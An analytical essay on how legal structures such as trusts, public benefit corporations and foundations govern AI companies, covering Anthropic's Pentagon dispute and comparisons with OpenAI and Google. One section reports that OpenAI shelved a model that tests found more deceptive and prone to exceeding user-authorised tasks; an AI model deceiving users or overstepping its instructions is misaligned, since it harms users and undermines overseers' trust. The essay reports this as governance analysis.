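A guardian whom investors can dismiss is likely to give way when the most money is at stake, which is when the mission most needs protection. Fried and Reiter accept much of this. They write that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they do not claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's investors had one.

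They defend the switch by arguing that investors probably would not use it when humanity was really in danger, because most would not strongly oppose caution and the rest might fear public criticism or government action. They expect investors to use it mainly against guardians who are being unreasonable.

This defence works best when everyone can see the danger. Suppose Lantern is worth $1 trillion and its guardians want to delay a model, which would cost investors $20 billion. The guardians believe that releasing it now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and do $10 trillion of damage to other people. The investors' expected loss from the disaster is $10 billion, which is less than the cost of the delay, so investors who consider only their shares should remove the guardians. But the expected damage to everyone else is $100 billion. Investors can therefore make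 a choice that is bad for the public even if they are not reckless and agree with the guardians about the risk.

Guardians could instead answer to public officials, as the directors of Danish foundations and the OpenAI Foundation do. These officials may be slow or poorly informed about AI, but they do not lose money when a company delays a product. Fried and Reiter make a good case that guardians should be accountable to someone, but a weaker case that they should be accountable to investors.

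Anthropic's arrangement has changed since Fried and Reiter's paper appeared in May 2026. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now jointly overrule the trust without the investors. Outside shareholders seem to have lost the protection that led Fried and Reiter to consider Anthropic a safer investment than OpenAI, but they still bought the shares.

### Tallarita on the limits of corporate governance

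Roberto Tallarita, also a law professor at Harvard, doubts that a better-designed board can solve the problem. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023), published soon after Altman's return to OpenAI, he argues that AI companies need so much outside money that even creative structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he also thinks that if an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. He accepts that good governance can help for a time but says it "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

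In *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?*, Tallarita (2024) treats Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI as evidence of how hard it is to commit a company to an enforceable social purpose. He warns policymakers that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake.

Fried and Reiter support part of this conclusion. They point out that if guardians at one or two companies turn down a dangerous but profitable project, rivals without guardians will rush to take it up. A law that covered every developer would not have this weakness. But a company may have to decide whether to release a model before any such law exists, so it still matters who sits on its board.

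### When founders depart from the mission

An organisation can be well protected from investors and still abandon its purpose. The founders of Ben & Jerry's, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, controlled the company through a special class of shares. Vermont law also let its directors consider employees and the local community as well as shareholders. Even so, Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's after the ice cream company's shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak. At xAI, the founder was also the person best placed to defend the public purpose.

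In Fried and Reiter's simple model, founders with control will support the mission when doing so raises profits, or when the satisfaction they get from it outweighs their own share of the lost profit. If a delay cut Anthropic's share price by 10% from the offer price, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, before counting the gifts they have promised. They may well accept such a loss, but holding 50.1% of the general vote does not oblige them to.

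*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) examines who can refuse when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its stated commitment to responsible development. Public shareholders can't, and the trust can only until the founders and employees join to overrule it. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may only be how a company talks to new investors, but it is a reason not to assume that the founders' control will serve the mission.

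A structure that protects the mission has to restrain founders as well as investors. The OpenAI Foundation's veto over changes to the company's mission does this in principle, because it binds whoever runs or owns the business. However, the veto is weakened because the foundation's board and the company's board share members.

### Who must consent to a change of purpose?

A company can change its stated purpose with a small change of wording. Anthropic's 2021 charter promised to develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", according to Willison (2026), who published copies of its filings. Later versions refer to humanity's "long term benefit". This change looks harmless, and the new wording may suit a safety-focused company better. But a company could use the same procedure to adopt a worse purpose, so who must agree to a change matters as much as the present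 wording.

Fried and Reiter say in their comparison of the two companies that Anthropic's trust can veto changes to the public benefit, but they say in their discussion of the charter that it cannot. The table follows their discussion of the charter.

| Structure | Who must consent to a change of purpose? | Could investors force the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Yes, if they have enough votes to replace the board |
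| Company with B Corp certification | The same people as without it; B Lab can only withdraw the label | The same as without it |
| Delaware PBC | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Yes, if they have enough votes to replace the board |
| Nevada benefit corporation, as xAI was | The board and, it appears, two-thirds of every class of shares | Only with two-thirds of every class and a willing board |
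| Delaware charity | The board, and members if the charter requires it; charity law still protects money already given | No, because it has none |
| Danish foundation-owned company | The foundation, for the company's purpose; the foundation's board and a public authority, for the foundation's own | No, as long as the foundation keeps its majority of the votes |
| Company with a veto share | The holders of the ordinary votes and the foundation with the veto | No |
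| OpenAI Group | The company's board, its shareholders and the OpenAI Foundation; California's attorney general gets notice but no veto | No |
| Anthropic | The board, where the trust elects four of seven directors, and a majority of the general vote, where the founders have 50.1% | No, unless the founders are divided and the board agrees |

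## Has legal form changed how AI companies behave?

The power to block a change of purpose is useful only if it affects what a company does. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) tries to check this by comparing the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' conduct. The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises large AI companies, published the study in November 2026.

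Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, chose to study three companies that all say they want AI to benefit humanity but have different legal forms. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit company, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a trust, and OpenAI has changed its structure twice. She can therefore compare the companies with each other, and compare OpenAI across its different structures.

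Lévesque concludes that the companies differ in structure but all resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". She thinks this is mainly because AI is so expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so even a fast-growing developer needs investors. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* describes a similar theory, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". It predicts that market pressure and weak legal safeguards will gradually lead a company to abandon its social mission.

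Lévesque makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that corporate structure alone does not force a company to keep to its mission. A few clear failures are enough to establish that, and the earlier sections contain some. The second is that these structures cannot withstand financial pressure. To establish that, Lévesque would need to know what the same companies would have done under another legal form, which nobody can observe.

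*Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), the announcement of the study, predicts that stock market listings will further weaken the companies' incentives to put their missions first, but will also give outsiders new ways to hold them to those missions. Shareholders can campaign, and securities law makes a listed company answerable for what it tells investors. Suppose Lantern Research, the imaginary AI company from earlier sections, says in its prospectus that it tests whether each model will help with biological weapons. If it skipped the tests and its shares fell when this came out, investors could sue for their losses.

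These remedies seem useful but limited. Anthropic's founders can outvote any shareholder campaign, and OpenAI's ordinary shareholders do not elect its board. A company can also avoid misleading investors by promising less. The Associated Press notes that Google's 2004 prospectus included the motto "Don't Be Evil", which was not legally binding. Experts told the AP that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

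### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies resolve every tension in favour of profit. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, under terms that prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* (Gioino, 2026), the contract came into doubt after Anthropic reportedly raised concerns about the department's use of Claude in the January 2026 raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

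The dates below come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, tells his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives him until 27 February to accept |
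| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August | A federal judge in San Francisco rules against the department |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington rules for the department, by two votes to one |

The two courts considered different legal grounds for the designation (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The San Francisco judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, while the Washington court upheld the designation under a 2018 procurement law. The Washington majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks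 (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). A strong commitment to a mission can therefore make a company look less reliable to a customer that does not share it. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review.

Amodei told CBS that Anthropic accepted 98% to 99% of the military's uses, as Fortune (2026) reported. He defended two limits, arguing that AI makes some forms of mass surveillance practical before the law has caught up, and that current models are too unpredictable to control weapons without a human. He knew of no case in which a user had encountered either limit.

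Losing the contract was a small sacrifice, since its full $200 million was about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue over the first nine months of 2026. The designation was a much bigger threat because it could have damaged Anthropic's partnerships with other businesses. The government was also considering the Defense Production Act to compel the company to cooperate. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that giving in could have damaged trust in Amodei within the AI industry, and Anthropic depends on researchers who can easily find other jobs. Investors still put $65 billion into the company in May. The refusal shows that Anthropic would take a serious commercial risk over its principles, but not that it would accept a lasting loss.

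### Did the trust have anything to do with it?

In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Amodei announced the refusal in his own name and offered to help the department move to another supplier. No public account appears to show that Anthropic's board voted on the decision or that the Long-Term Benefit Trust took part. The directors probably discussed a threat of this size, and Richard Fontaine, a trustee who runs a national security think tank, would have been an obvious person to consult. But there is no public evidence that either happened.

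Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. In this case the managers had already chosen the more cautious course, so the trustees did not need to restrain them. The trust may have helped by making it harder for investors to restrain Amodei. Semafor's *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* reported a lack of investor support. A board with an investor majority might have told him to sign, though there is no evidence that Anthropic's investors tried to make him do so.

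Eldar and Ørberg think the difference in structure helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they call Anthropic a "socially oriented" business, one that exists to carry out its mission directly. They regard OpenAI since its restructuring as mainly an "income-generating" business, whose profits can pay for a charity's work on health and other causes. OpenAI's directors can therefore defend a controversial contract as a source of money for good causes, an argument Anthropic's directors would find harder to make.

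This is a plausible account of how structure could influence a board's reasoning, but Eldar and Ørberg offer no evidence that either board reasoned this way. The distinction has also become less clear since they wrote in April. Anthropic now has its Public Benefit Fund, so its directors could argue that a profitable contract would help pay for charity too.

The companies' stated positions were also closer than their decisions suggest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that its agreement with the department also prohibited domestic surveillance. According to Scoop, researchers nevertheless cite that agreement as evidence that OpenAI's growing focus on revenue increases the risk of mission drift. The 2025 restructuring is hard to blame for OpenAI's move towards military work, which began earlier. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024 and won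 a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. It did both while the charity still managed the business and investors' returns were capped.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

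The decision to withdraw the model fits OpenAI Group's charter, under which directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. But a manager gave the public explanation, and no public account appears to credit the company's board, the OpenAI Foundation or the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Managers may have acted alone or consulted the committee privately. They may also have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to reject it, in which case the committee's power would have affected the outcome without being used.

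OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers let its models handle their email, files and purchases, and would not want one that deceived them or exceeded its instructions. A scandal could also have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. The delay was fairly short, because the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI gave up some revenue to meet its own safety standards, which is to its credit, but a careful company of any legal form might have done the same.

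### What Google does without a special structure

Google is the most useful comparison because it develops similar models without a charity, a trust or PBC status. Its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware company. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index lists Google DeepMind as part of a for-profit company and describes the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic as uncommon.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
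|---|---|---|---|
| What must directors aim at? | Shareholders' financial interests | The mission on safety and security; a balance on other matters | A balance of profit, people affected and public benefit |
| When did it first publish a safety framework? | May 2024 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Does it publicly call for rules on the most advanced AI? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it win a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

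The frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities each company tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. Google, the last of the three to publish, did so only eight months after Anthropic, the first. Californian law now requires large developers to publish such a framework, whatever their legal form. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the positions on regulation of five large developers, including these three, and found a variety of proposals but few clear rules.

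Google has also turned down military work. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. An ordinary company can therefore refuse a valuable contract if its managers want to or its staff push them hard enough.

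In February 2025 Google dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance without needing to amend its charter or ask an outside guardian. The two PBCs' policies on military use are not much better protected. Anthropic had loosened its own terms for national security customers before the dispute, and the trust has no direct veto over them. OpenAI's charter may protect such a policy if it counts as a safety matter, but the charter does not define the term.

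Google is an imperfect comparison because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes through a special class of shares. Outside shareholders cannot replace its board, so Google already has one of the protections that the PBCs' founders wanted. Google could also fund AI research from its advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise money from investors. If all three behave similarly, legal form may have no effect, or the PBCs' structures may offset financial pressure that Google never faced.

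### Why the evidence is weak

Founders choose a company's structure and also set its early safety policies, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose 20 of 100 AI companies have cautious founders. Fifteen of those 20 companies are PBCs, as are eight of the other 80. Companies with cautious founders delay 80% of their risky models and the others delay 20%, whatever their legal form. The PBCs would then delay about 59% of their risky models, and the ordinary companies about 24%. An outsider could easily conclude that PBC status makes companies more careful, although it has no effect in this example.

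With 100 companies, a researcher could compare cautious founders who chose different legal forms. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and they differ in size, income and leadership as well as structure. Fried and Reiter count only three companies, including an ice-cream maker, where self-appointed guardians can override investors who want profit.

A change of legal form within one company would be better evidence, because the founders stay the same. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, but the company was only 14 months old, so it had little earlier conduct to compare. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI still described itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later. That suggests the status had little influence on how the company ran, although the description could have been a lawyer's mistake. OpenAI changed its form in 2025,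 but its revenue, competitors and models were changing quickly at the same time.

Competition can also make companies with different structures behave alike. In 2024 Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without such safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar provision in 2025. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading developers had backed away from some of their safety protocols. If every company is responding to its rivals, comparing them could miss an effect of structure, because a guardian might make its company more careful than it would otherwise be while competition makes the whole industry less careful.

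Outsiders also see very little of what guardians do. The Long-Term Benefit Trust does not have to make public filings about its work, as loops points out. If a trustee phoned Amodei and persuaded him to delay a model, the public would probably see only a later release date. Failures could also go unnoticed, such as a trustee asking for a delay and accepting a refusal.

### Founders' intentions, or rare decisions

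On one reading, legal structures mostly reflect what founders already want. Anthropic's leaders wanted limits on military use and defended them, and Musk gave up xAI's benefit corporation status when he no longer wanted it. Google had no special legal structure when its managers adopted a pledge and later dropped it. This reading explains most of the known decisions without giving the trust or the OpenAI Foundation any role. It also fits PBC law, whose safe harbour protects directors whether or not they choose caution.

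The other reading is that guardians matter in the rare decisions where managers want to put profit first. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly". Such decisions may not have come yet. If OpenAI and Anthropic each faced two very costly safety decisions a year, and a guardian would change the outcome of one in 20, there would be an 81% chance of seeing no effect in the first year. The OpenAI Foundation has had its present powers for only about 13 months, and Anthropic's trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in February 2026, so the lack of visible interventions is weak evidence that they would not act.

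OpenAI's directors overruled management once, when they dismissed Altman in 2023. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, so it was not a clear dispute about safety. It shows that guardians will sometimes act, although the decision was reversed after five days.

The evidence is better that legal form affected OpenAI's restructuring, because two state attorneys general could press its leaders to keep the charity in control. An ordinary company could have reorganised without involving them. This is hard to explain on the first reading, because the law obstructed something that OpenAI's leaders wanted.

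That episode concerned who would control the company, and legal structures may do more to preserve existing control than to change decisions about AI models. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, argues that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI started with one and used the form to make room for profit. The first reading seems more accurate for the product and contract decisions that are public so far, but it is a much less reliable prediction for a decision where caution would cost tens of billions of dollars and the managers wanted to go ahead.
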